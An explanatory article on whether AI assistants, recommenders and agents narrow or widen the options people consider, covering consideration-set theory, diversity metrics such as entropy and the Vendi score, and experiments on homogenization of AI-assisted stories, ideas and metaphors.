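# Does AI Assistance Narrow or Widen the Options People Consider?

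## What does it mean for AI to narrow or widen someone's options?

People now make many choices with help from AI systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. When someone asks for story ideas, holiday plans or a good cordless drill, a chatbot replies with a short list. Recommendation algorithms determine which films and products appear at the top of a page. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person, can compare products and place an order. Researchers in psychology, marketing, economics, computer science and philosophy have studied whether this kind of help leads people to consider more options or fewer.

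Studies of whether AI narrows or widens people's options can seem to contradict each other, partly because "options" can mean several things. A person may have many options available but never think of most of them. Each person in a group may also consider more ideas than before, while the group as a whole ends up with fewer different ones.

### Available, considered, chosen

The available set contains all the options a person could take, whether or not they think of them. The consideration set contains the options the person weighs before choosing. The final choice is the option they take.

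An option can be available to many people but considered by few of them. In 2008 Buick was the top-ranked American car in *Consumer Reports* and anyone could buy one, but few US consumers would even consider it (Ding, Gaskin and Hauser, 2009). In California almost two-thirds of consumers rejected cars from General Motors, Buick's maker, without evaluating them. Sales figures alone would not reveal this, because a buyer who compared ten cars and a buyer who looked at one can end up buying the same car.

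Which options people consider also explains much of what is usually attributed to their preferences. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, report an earlier analysis by Hauser of people's brand choices. Knowing which brands a person considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in those choices, and knowing how they rated those brands against each other accounted for the other 22%.

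### Why people weigh only a few options

Consideration sets are small. Hauser and Wernerfelt cite a median of four shampoos, out of more than 30 on the market. In a database of market forecasts for new products, average set sizes for 23 kinds of goods ranged from 2.2 brands for air freshener to 6.9 for beer.

Their explanation is that each extra option costs some effort and brings a shrinking benefit. How good a brand turns out to be varies with the occasion (a wine that suits one dinner is wrong for the next), so what a set of brands is worth to a shopper is the expected value of the best one in it, minus the effort of comparing them. A shopper who already considers *n* brands should add another only if

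E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁

where *u* is the benefit of a brand net of its price and *d* is the cost of considering one more. Suppose the brands are equally good on average and vary independently along a bell curve. A second brand then raises the expected best by 0.56 standard deviations, a third by 0.28, a fourth by 0.18 and a fifth by 0.13. When Hauser and Wernerfelt fitted the model to four product categories, the average cost came out at roughly 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. A shopper with that cost stops at three brands. Halve a cost of 0.25 and the same shopper goes on to five.

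An AI system that gathers prices and reviews reduces the effort of finding and judging options, so on this account it should widen what people consider. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) offers some support, citing research in which tools that recommend search queries expanded consideration sets. But the same arithmetic can also narrow what people consider. A shopper with four good brands already on the screen gains only 0.13 from a fifth. If the AI did not list that fifth brand, finding and judging it takes as much effort as before, so it is sensible to stop at the AI's list.

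The effort of considering options partly explains how many of them people weigh, but which ones they weigh depends a good deal on what comes to mind. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. In one, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. Of those dishes, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49% did for how well they suited the restrictions.

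People seem to keep a rough score of what has been good in the past, recall a few high-scoring options, and use the details of the situation mainly to pick among them. This shortcut works well in general. In simulations by Morris and colleagues with 1,000 possible actions, the best number to consider was between 2 and 12, provided that past value was an imperfect guide to present value. The shortcut works badly in unusual situations, where the best option may never have been much good before. An outside suggestion can add the most in these situations.

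Thinking of one option can also bring others to mind. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models this process. Each option has a fixed chance of coming to mind at the start. The person then adds the options they associate with the starting ones, then the options they associate with those. An option that isn't linked to a starting one, directly or indirectly, isn't considered. If this is right, a suggestion from an AI system might add several options or only itself, depending on what it reminds the person of.

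When someone asks a language model what to buy, the model replaces their memory as the source of options. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call the list it produces a generated set. They asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category, with web search switched off. Some large brands never appeared, including Eddie Bauer and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, Braun and Philips for coffee makers, and Craftsman for cordless drills. When the prompt realistically described a buyer's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When it used wording from the brands' own marketing, the figures were 81.3% and 88.5%. So the models did contain information about both brands, but mostly didn't retrieve it in response to ordinary requests. Results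 might well differ with web search on, but the study is a clear case of options dropping out of consideration while remaining available.

### What makes an option real

Counting the items on a list overstates a person's options if some of the items are not real options. To be real, an option has to be feasible, acceptable, understood by the person, and different enough from the others to matter.

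People can think an action is feasible when it isn't, or infeasible when it is. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action. By this definition, someone who plans to see a painting tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed, has generated an option with zero feasibility. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, covers the opposite mistake. It holds that something is an option only if the person takes it to be feasible for themselves. Someone from a disadvantaged background may be able to imagine becoming a doctor but not see it as something they could do.

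Psychologists who study how ideas arise can reasonably treat options as entirely mental, but this works less well for judging whether a person has gained or lost options. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes someone who deliberates among several courses of action, chooses the best, and then learns that it was the only one open. The person judges that the choice lacked something. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends a closed museum adds an option to the person's consideration set but not to the available set.

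Understanding matters because people can't weigh an option they know only by name. In the cost model, only brands that the consumer has evaluated can enter the consideration set. If a patient reads five drug names on a screen but knows what only one of the drugs does, the patient is weighing only that drug.

Acceptability rules out alternatives that people would take only in desperation. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whose account Bornschein discusses, calls a choice non-voluntary when a person makes it because the alternatives they believe they face are unacceptable. The person's beliefs determine which alternatives count, but an objective standard, perhaps well-being, determines whether those alternatives are acceptable. Wall thinks the options' actual worth matters as well as their worth in the person's eyes. This seems right for AI advice, since a persuasive system could make poor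 options look good.

How much the options differ also matters. The gains of 0.28 and 0.18 in the cost model depend on brands varying independently. A new brand that is exactly as good as one already in the set on every occasion adds nothing to the expected best, but still takes time to consider. For the same reason, ten rewordings of one essay topic are close to a single option.

### From suggestion to delegation

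AI systems can intervene in a choice more or less strongly.

| What the AI does | What the person can still do | What changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Adds suggestions | Weigh them alongside their own ideas | Consideration set |
| Ranks | Read the whole list, in the AI's order | Attention within the list |
| Filters | Look elsewhere for what the AI left out | Consideration set |
| Restricts | Choose only from what the AI permits | Available set |
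| Chooses | Veto, at most | Final choice |

AI assistance becomes restriction when it makes some options unavailable. The AI system picks the possible actions, called an action set, and the person must choose from them. If the person lets the system choose instead, that is delegation.

Engineers have used a similar scale for decades. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints a version with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 2 the computer offers every alternative. Narrowing starts at level 3, where it offers only a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. Software at level 3 is common. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on tools in which a person and an AI system explore data together, and in 20 of those papers the system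 offered a few options instead of the full set.

A system's position on the ladder is a design decision and isn't determined by its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes this point by defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. A very capable agent can still be designed to stop at regular intervals and consult its user.

The ladder is ordered by control, but actual effects can depart from that order. A ranking works as a filter if nobody reads past the third item. Malthouse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which shopping software reduced the number of alternatives people considered and the order of the list concentrated attention near the top. Suggestions can also keep a person from considering something they would otherwise have thought of. When people delegate a choice, the set of options the machine considers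 matters too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an environment for studying markets in which AI agents shop for consumers, most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, however many search results they received.

### Four people and one list

Suppose four people are each deciding how to spend a free day. The first is considering options A and B, the second C and D, the third E and F, and the fourth G and H, so the group is considering eight options in total. All four then ask the same AI system, which gives everyone the same list of A, C, E and G, and they consider only the options on that list. Each person now considers four options rather than two, while the group as a whole considers four rather than eight.

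Individual breadth, or how many different options one person considers, has doubled from two to four. Collective diversity, or how much the options differ across the group, has halved from eight to four if one counts them. It is therefore correct to say either that the AI widened the options people consider or that it narrowed them. The available set did not change, since B, D, F and H are still as possible as they were, but nobody is considering them.

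The effect on final choices can be even larger. Before the AI, the four people were certain to make four different choices, because no two of them shared an option. Afterwards, they may make four different choices, or three, or they may all choose A. This kind of fall in collective diversity is called homogenization. Distinctiveness, which is how unusual one person's choices are compared with the population's, also falls for anyone who would have picked B.

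Much depends on the assumption that people drop their own ideas. If they keep them and add the list, the first person considers A, B, C, E and G. Each person then considers five options, and the group still considers eight in total. But any two people now share four of their five options, when before they shared none. The choice of measure can therefore determine the answer in advance, because counting distinct options shows no loss and measuring overlap shows a large one.

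Whether the loss matters depends on what the group is doing. It matters very little when four strangers have the same shortlist of toothpastes, but when four laboratories looking for a treatment have the same shortlist, they lose half the approaches that someone might have tried. Each laboratory still has good reason to feel better informed when it looks only at its own list.

### Compared with what?

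Judging whether AI narrows or widens someone's options requires an unaided baseline, which is what the same people, or comparable ones, would have considered or chosen without the AI. A list of five shampoos is short compared with the 30 on the market but longer than the four that a typical shopper considers. The brand omissions that Malthouse and colleagues found are relative to the whole market. They give manufacturers good reason to worry, but they do not show that shoppers who ask a chatbot consider fewer brands than they otherwise would, since most shoppers pass over most brands anyway.

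It is hard to observe which options people would consider without AI. When Morris and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had considered, they typically named two to four items, and more when they had more time. But memory is fallible. In *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set*, Guevara (2026) proposes using records of past choices instead, since a person must have considered whatever they chose. Guevara proves that these records can be used to estimate people's preferences reliably if the options, their attributes and the person's tastes stay the same from one occasion to the next. In simulations where the attributes changed, the method failed. Records also omit options a person considered but never chose, so they give only a minimum for the number considered, which may be much higher. And once someone starts shopping with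 an AI system, their records no longer show only unaided choices. An experiment that randomly gives the AI to some people and withholds it from others avoids most of these problems.

A good baseline is not enough to determine whether a change in the set of options is good for the person. Guo and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of shoppers who give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. Without AI, a shopper compares a high-quality product with a low-quality one and buys the high-quality one. An AI assistant then replaces the low-quality product with a middling one, so the shopper still considers two products. Competition has made the high-quality product cheaper, but its higher price stands out more beside the middling product. Some shoppers switch to the middling product and lose more in quality than they save in price.

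## How can the variety of options be measured?

To find out whether AI has narrowed a set of options, researchers need to measure how varied the set is with and without the AI. Many measures exist, and one can show narrowing while another shows widening on the same data. Several come from ecology, where biologists needed to compare the variety of species in different places.

Suppose each person in two groups of 100 chooses a museum, a concert, a hike or a bike ride for a free day. In the first group, 25 people choose each option. In the second, 70 choose the museum and 10 choose each of the others. Most people would call the second group less varied, but the number of distinct options is four in both, because that count doesn't depend on how many people choose each one.

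### Measures based on shares

Other measures use each option's share of the choices. Here pᵢ is the share of option *i*, and *S* is the number of options.

| Measure | Formula | Even group | Lopsided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct options | S | 4 | 4 |
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Normalized entropy | H / log₂ S | 1 | 0.68 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 2ᴴ | 4 | 2.6 |
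| Effective number, inverse Simpson | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 4 | 1.9 |

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain we would be about a randomly picked person's choice. In bits, it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify that choice. The even group takes two questions. In the lopsided group, the best first question is whether the person chose the museum, and 70% of the time the answer is yes and no more questions are needed.

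Changes in entropy are easy to misread because entropy is not a number of options. Jost points out in *Entropy and diversity* that eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have an entropy of 4. So an AI system that cut sixteen equally common options to eight would lower the entropy by only a quarter. Jost therefore converts entropy into the effective number of options, which is how many equally common options would have the same entropy. For the lopsided group, this is about 2.6.

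The inverse Simpson index gives a lower figure for the same group. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two random draws from the group land on the same option, which is 0.52 here, and one divided by 0.52 is 1.9. Jost shows that the count and both effective numbers belong to one family:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Rare options count for less as *q* increases. Setting *q* to 0 gives the plain count, letting it approach 1 gives 2ᴴ, and setting it to 2 gives the inverse Simpson index. As *q* approaches infinity, only the most popular option counts, and the lopsided group scores 1/0.7, or 1.4. Jost favours *q* = 1, which weights each option exactly by its frequency, and calls effective numbers the "true" diversities. Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) dispute that name in *Is there a "true" diversity?*. For AI, low values of *q* suit the worry that minority options will vanish, and high values suit the worry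 that everyone will crowd onto one option.

Normalized entropy is entropy divided by the highest value possible for that number of options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Basic B**** Effect* to compare AI agents' choices with people's own, because some people in their data had interests in more categories than others. But the division removes information about the number of categories, so a person whose interests are split evenly scores 1 whether there are two categories or twenty.

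### One person's options and the group's

Effective numbers can also separate individual breadth from collective diversity. Jost's method does this for ecological communities, and a person's list of options can stand in for a community. Averaging the entropies of the lists and raising two to that power gives the effective number of options per person. Raising two to the entropy of the pooled lists gives the effective number for the group. Dividing the group's number by the per-person number gives the effective number of different lists, which is 1 when everyone has the same list and equals the number of people when no two lists overlap.

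This helps with the earlier case in which four people each started with two options and then received the same four suggestions from an AI system.

| | Options per person | Effective options in the group | Effective number of different lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| The AI's list replaces their own ideas | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| They add the AI's list to their own ideas | 5 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

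In the last row, the effective number is below the plain count of eight because everyone is considering four of the options, while only one person is considering each of the other four. The figure of 1.3 means that the four lists have become nearly identical.

Dividing raw entropies instead would hide much of this. Jost imagines two bird communities, in Costa Rica and Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared between them. The ratio of raw Shannon entropies gives a similarity of 0.85, and the same ratio for another popular index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², gives 0.99. The ratio of effective numbers is 0.5, the lowest value possible for two equally weighted communities.

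### When options resemble each other

All of these formulas treat any two options as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold object in *Measuring diversity* that such formulas give six species of barnacle the same diversity as six dramatically different species.

Embeddings offer a way round this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists indicates how much the texts differ. The most popular measure is the average over all pairs of items:

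mean pairwise distance = Σ dᵢⱼ / (number of pairs)

Here dᵢⱼ is usually the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If the four ways to spend the day are completely different, with a distance of 1 between each pair, the mean distance is the chance that two people chose differently, which is about 0.75 in the even group and 0.48 in the lopsided one.

Mean pairwise distance rises more slowly as variety grows, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score*. Four wholly unlike options in equal shares score 0.75, eight score 0.875 and sixteen score 0.94, so doubling the options from eight to sixteen adds only about 0.06. The measure can also give a less varied set a higher score. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) compare sixteen points spread evenly over a square, which score 0.71, with sixteen points placed four to a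 corner, which score 0.91. A group whose ideas fall into a few widely separated clusters can therefore score higher than a group in which every idea is different.

Effective rank deals with the first of these properties. It estimates how many independent directions the items vary in. Friedman and Dieng's version, the Vendi score, starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of the *n* items, from 0 for wholly unlike to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by *n* and finding its eigenvalues λ, which indicate how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, yields numbers that add up to 1. The formula then treats these as shares:

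effective rank = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score is the effective number calculated from eigenvalues instead of shares. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that the two are equal when the options are completely dissimilar, so the even group scores 4 and the lopsided group 2.6. If the hike and the bike ride have a similarity of 0.8, the scores fall to 3.3 and 2.4, while the measures based on shares don't change.

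*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) uses a version that first subtracts the average embedding from every item, then calculates the score from the variance along each direction. Subtracting the average removes one direction, so the even group would score 3 instead of 4, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. Burtch's score depends only on how the variance divides among directions, not on its total, so it would stay the same if every idea moved halfway towards the average. Burtch also reports mean pairwise distance, since items can be close together on average and still vary in many directions.

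Mironov and Prokhorenkova set three requirements for a measure of diversity: the score should rise when items move apart, a duplicate should add less to it than a new item would, and small changes in distance should not make it jump. None of the existing measures they examined met all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical.

### How unusual one person's choices are

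Distinctiveness needs a different kind of measure, because it compares one person with a population. Matz and colleagues measured it as inverse popularity, taking the median popularity of everything a person had chosen and reversing the scale. In their Facebook data, 12,353 users followed the rapper Eminem and 69 followed the singer Edith Piaf, so following Piaf is the more distinctive choice.

In the even group, everyone's choice has a popularity of 25%. In the lopsided group, the 70 museum visitors have become less distinctive because their choice has a popularity of 70%, while the other 30 people have become more distinctive because each of their choices has a popularity of 10%. Homogenization can make some individuals stand out more. Inverse popularity also doesn't measure range. A person who watches the biggest hit in each of ten genres has broad but undistinctive taste, while someone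 who listens only to obscure Norwegian metal has narrow but distinctive taste.

### Why measures disagree about the same data

Part of the disagreement is about what "varied" means. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one component at a time, and tested whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to only one component. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on real sentences. Graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a network before scoring them, performed best, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi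 score.

The choice of embedding model also affects how well mean pairwise distance works. Su and colleagues found that it measured both variety and balance poorly with a small model called MiniLM, and reasonably well with a second model. With a third, it measured balance well but variety poorly. Matz and colleagues used MiniLM and mean pairwise distance for one of their two diversity measures in an experiment on films, books and podcasts. They compared about a dozen descriptions at a time rather than thousands of sentences, so the weakness found with MiniLM may not apply there. Still, their findings are better supported where their entropy measure agrees.

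Measures of wording and measures of meaning can also give different results. "Go for a hike in the hills" and "spend the day walking up mountains" share almost no words but propose much the same thing. A common measure of wording, the number of distinct short phrases divided by the total number of phrases, would score this pair as very diverse. A good embedding would place the two close together. Burtch measured entries to coding contests both ways for this reason.

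The number of distinct options a study finds depends on its sample size. If researchers draw five people at random from a large population with the lopsided shares, they will find 2.2 distinct options on average, compared with 3.6 if they draw twenty. If a study counted themes in 200 AI-assisted stories and 100 unaided ones, it could find more variety in the AI-assisted stories just because there were more of them. Effective rank also grows with the number of items, so Burtch drew 50 entries from each contest, repeated the draw three times and averaged the results.

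Finally, the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a result. In the experiment by Matz and colleagues, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150, and an AI agent that knew nothing about them chose the same number. The agent's choices were less evenly spread across genres than random picks from the catalogue, by 0.10 standard deviations. But people's own choices were 0.36 below random, so the agent's were more evenly spread than theirs. In the Facebook study, a similar agent reduced the spread across categories compared with a random selection of pages that each person already followed. That agent could choose only from those pages, so the study could not test whether an agent introduces people to anything new. Of the three baselines, people's fresh choices are the closest to what they would do without AI.

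### What people considered

All these formulas need a list of options. Researchers can list what people wrote or bought, but they have to infer a consideration set because it is in someone's head.

Researchers can ask people afterward which options they considered, but memory is fallible, and Guevara notes that the options people name may partly reflect what they like. Asking beforehand avoids the memory problem but may prompt people to think of more options than they otherwise would.

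Clicks and search queries can be counted without relying on people's memory, but the counts are hard to interpret. In the first experiment of *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who searched with a language model made 1.9 queries per task, against 2.5 for those who used a traditional search engine. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean they searched less, because their queries were also more complex (scoring 3.4 against 1.8), and one complex query could cover as much as several simpler ones.

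Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, recorded much more of the process. Participants searched several thousand live events in New York, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. Some used menus and filters, some used an AI chat, and some used both. People with only the chat had no menu of event types, so they asked for what they assumed was there, and they often searched too narrowly or for things the catalogue didn't contain. They also tended to take one of the first events in the reply instead of examining the whole list. Counting the events on the screen would therefore have overstated how many they considered, and recording only their final choices would not have shown how they searched or how much of the list they examined.

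Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, which can show that someone never reached the bottom of a list. But people may look at an option without considering it, for example because its description is confusing. Eye trackers also can't detect options that people remember but that never appear on the screen.

Economists instead try to infer which options people considered from the choices they made. One approach assigns a probability to every possible consideration set. Guevara points out that the number of sets doubles with each added option. Four options allow 16 sets, and the 30 shampoos in the earlier example allow more than a billion.

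Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, showed how to infer which options people consider from how demand responds to changes in the options. Take two insurance plans, A and B. If everyone compares both, a small price rise for A moves as many people to B as an equal rise for B moves to A. Now suppose that A's customers look at B only when A becomes more expensive. They respond to a rise in A's price but don't notice a rise in B's, so the two effects are no longer equal. The size of the gap indicates how likely people are to consider each plan. In the working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017) recovered these probabilities in a laboratory experiment from final choices alone, then applied the method to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare drug insurance.

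The method yields probabilities across many consumers, not the list of options that one person weighed. It also needs a known menu of options whose features change, and someone thinking up a story has no such menu. These limits are one reason most studies of AI measure outputs, such as finished stories, lists of ideas or purchases. Outputs are also easy to collect, and anyone can run them through an embedding model.

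But outputs are weak evidence of what people considered. All 100 people in the lopsided group might have weighed all four options, with 70 preferring the museum, or those 70 might have thought only of the museum. Every measure of their choices would be the same in both cases. If an AI system turned an even group into a lopsided one, it might have kept people from seeing the other options, or it might have truthfully told them that the museum had a superb new exhibition.

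Even perfect knowledge of people's consideration sets would not show how much their actions can determine what happens next, which empowerment measures, or whether their choices are their own, which tests of autonomy assess. Also, when an AI agent chooses for people, they may not have considered even the option it picked, so records of choices no longer give a minimum for the consideration set.

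## Does brainstorming or writing with AI make people's ideas more alike?

In most experiments, people who brainstorm or write with a language model produce work that is more alike than the work of people who don't use one. The average effect is probably small, and one large experiment found the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between experiments in which part of the work the AI supplied and what the people without AI were doing.

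### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some writers had no AI, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Almost nine in ten of those limited to one idea requested it. Another 600 people then rated the stories, without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

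Readers rated the stories 5.4% more novel when the writer could get one idea from the AI, and 8.1% more novel when the writer could get five. Ratings of usefulness, which covered how publishable a story seemed and how well it suited young readers, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the gain came from writers who had scored poorly on a short creativity test. When they could get five ideas, their stories did about as well as those of the most creative writers, whom the AI barely helped.

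To measure collective diversity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and calculated its similarity to the average of all the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with unaided writers, similarity was 0.87 points higher among writers who could get one AI idea and 0.72 points higher among those who could get five. Short adventure stories are all fairly close together on this scale. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases came to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These percentages are rough because the range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories.

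The stories seem to have converged because writers anchored on the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Stories by people who used the button were about 5% more similar to the AI's idea than unaided stories were to an AI idea picked at random. The button also sent GPT-4 the same prompt for everyone writing on a topic. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average, so many had several starting points, but as a group they still wrote less varied stories than people who had no AI ideas.

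Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but everyone ends up with a narrower range of stories. The writers may not have noticed the gain, since those with access to AI rated their own stories no more novel or useful than the other writers rated theirs. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors have since reported the same pattern in humour caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

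### Nine people invent the same toy

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could not choose what to ask GPT-4, and people who write their own prompts might get more varied answers. Experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung give some evidence on this. They found that people using ChatGPT produced more original and useful ideas than people who worked alone or with a search engine. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch later reanalyzed the data from the five experiments to measure how much the ideas differed from each other.

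The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a task in which participants invented a toy using a fan and a brick. Among the ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with other people's, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In the group without AI, every idea was unique.

The toy is an extreme case, but ideas were also less diverse with ChatGPT in most of the other tasks. Knowledge at Wharton reports that ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. All the comparisons draw on the same five experiments, so this is weaker evidence than 37 separate experiments would be. One experiment showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that its task was so constrained that people's ideas had little room to vary even without AI.

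Part of the overlap arose because users often typed similar prompts. Being able to ask for anything adds little variety if everyone pastes in the task.

### How large is the effect?

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. Some of these studies used embeddings to measure similarity, and others used expert ratings. To put such different scales together, a meta-analysis converts each result into a standardized difference:

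d = (mean similarity with AI − mean similarity without AI) / standard deviation

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of the review, reports a pooled figure of 0.334, meaning that AI raised similarity by a third of a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random AI-assisted text has a 59% chance of being closer to the rest of its group than a random unaided text is to the rest of its own. That chance would be 50% if AI made no difference.

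A reader comparing two stories would never notice this shift, but De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that it may still matter when very large numbers of people use similar systems. With more users, fewer people remain unaffected and able to supply the missing variety, even though the shift itself is no larger.

The 19 studies yielded 61 effect sizes, because many reported several measures or tasks. Results from the same study tend to be similar, so treating all 61 as independent would make the average look more certain than it is. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies.

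De Rooij and Biskjaer also tested for publication bias. Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find convergence than studies that find no effect, which would inflate the average. Small studies are imprecise and need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if those without significant results go unpublished, the published small studies will usually show larger effects than the big ones. They concluded that publication bias did not explain their result, which also held up in their other robustness checks. With only 19 studies, though, such tests can miss a moderate bias.

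AI's effect on similarity depended on the kind of task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes four groups of tasks: idea generation, open-ended divergent thinking, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people had to solve a defined problem such as improving public transport, and weaker in divergent thinking, where they might list creative uses for a paperclip. People with a specific problem may rely more on an answer that already fits it. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues, which found no clear drop in variety, is compatible with this pattern if AI has the most influence on moderately constrained tasks and very tightly constrained tasks leave little variety to remove.

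An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did somewhat better individually on creative tasks (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). Hedges' *g* is nearly the same as *d*, with a correction for small samples, and the second value is negative because it refers to diversity instead of similarity. An effect of 0.86 would raise the 59% above to 73%. De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is probably better, because they studied homogenization specifically and could include work up to early 2026. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of two and a half, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, even though both reviews found that AI makes ideas more alike.

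### An experiment in which AI added variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Their 844 volunteers, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals or users of Reddit, submitted 3,414 creative uses for a tyre, a table and three other everyday objects. Before submitting each idea, participants ranked a set of example ideas by creativity.

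In the condition without AI, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, so each answer became an example for the people who came next, in chains of 20 responses. In the other conditions, the examples included either a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying they came from AI.

Participants who saw many AI ideas gave more varied answers as a group. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is how often a score from one condition is higher than a score from the other, minus how often it is lower. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. For high exposure to AI, it was 0.31 when the ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not. With only a few AI ideas, variety rose slightly when the ideas were unlabeled (0.11), but there was no detectable rise when they were labeled. The originality of individual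 answers, which the researchers scored with a language model trained on human ratings, did not change. Doshi and Hauser, by contrast, had found that AI made stories better but less varied.

In chains without AI ideas, the distance between ideas fell by 0.39 points per response on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over a full chain, as people looked at the last few suggestions and offered something similar. When the examples included many AI ideas, the trend was 0.53 to 0.57 points per response higher, so the distance rose slightly instead. These estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals running from below 0.1 to about 1. Still, the effect is plausible because the ChatGPT ideas did not depend on what earlier participants had written, so they kept bringing in material from outside the chain.

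### Who supplies the idea and who supplies the words

Another experiment varied the AI's role in writing. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, recruited 318 native and 326 non-native English writers, who had 34 first languages between them. Each person wrote metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class, by completing the sentences "It feels like…" and "This is because…".

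One group wrote metaphors without AI. In the group Dong and Yakura call AI ideation, people received five suggestions from GPT-4o before they began, each with a metaphor and an explanation, and could adopt, adapt or ignore them. In the AI refinement group, people had to write a metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested five explanations for it. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so lower numbers mean more variety.

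| Average similarity of metaphors | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refinement | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ideation made the metaphors clearly more alike. Refinement had no detectable effect on the metaphors, which people thought up alone, but it made the explanations more alike. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphors and explanations together, refinement produced as much convergence as ideation did. The term "refinement" slightly understates GPT-4o's role, since it drafted half the answer. In both arrangements, the text that the AI helped write became more alike.

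Without AI, the non-native writers' metaphors were more diverse than the native writers', and readers rated them about as highly. When writers used AI to generate ideas, this gap in diversity shrank until it was no longer detectable. Dong and Yakura treat this as the loss of a collective advantage, but the evidence is weak. A direct test of whether the gap had changed was not significant (p = 0.28), so the shrinkage could be chance. The study also measured diversity with MiniLM, the small embedding model that did poorly at measuring variety in Su and colleagues' comparison, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

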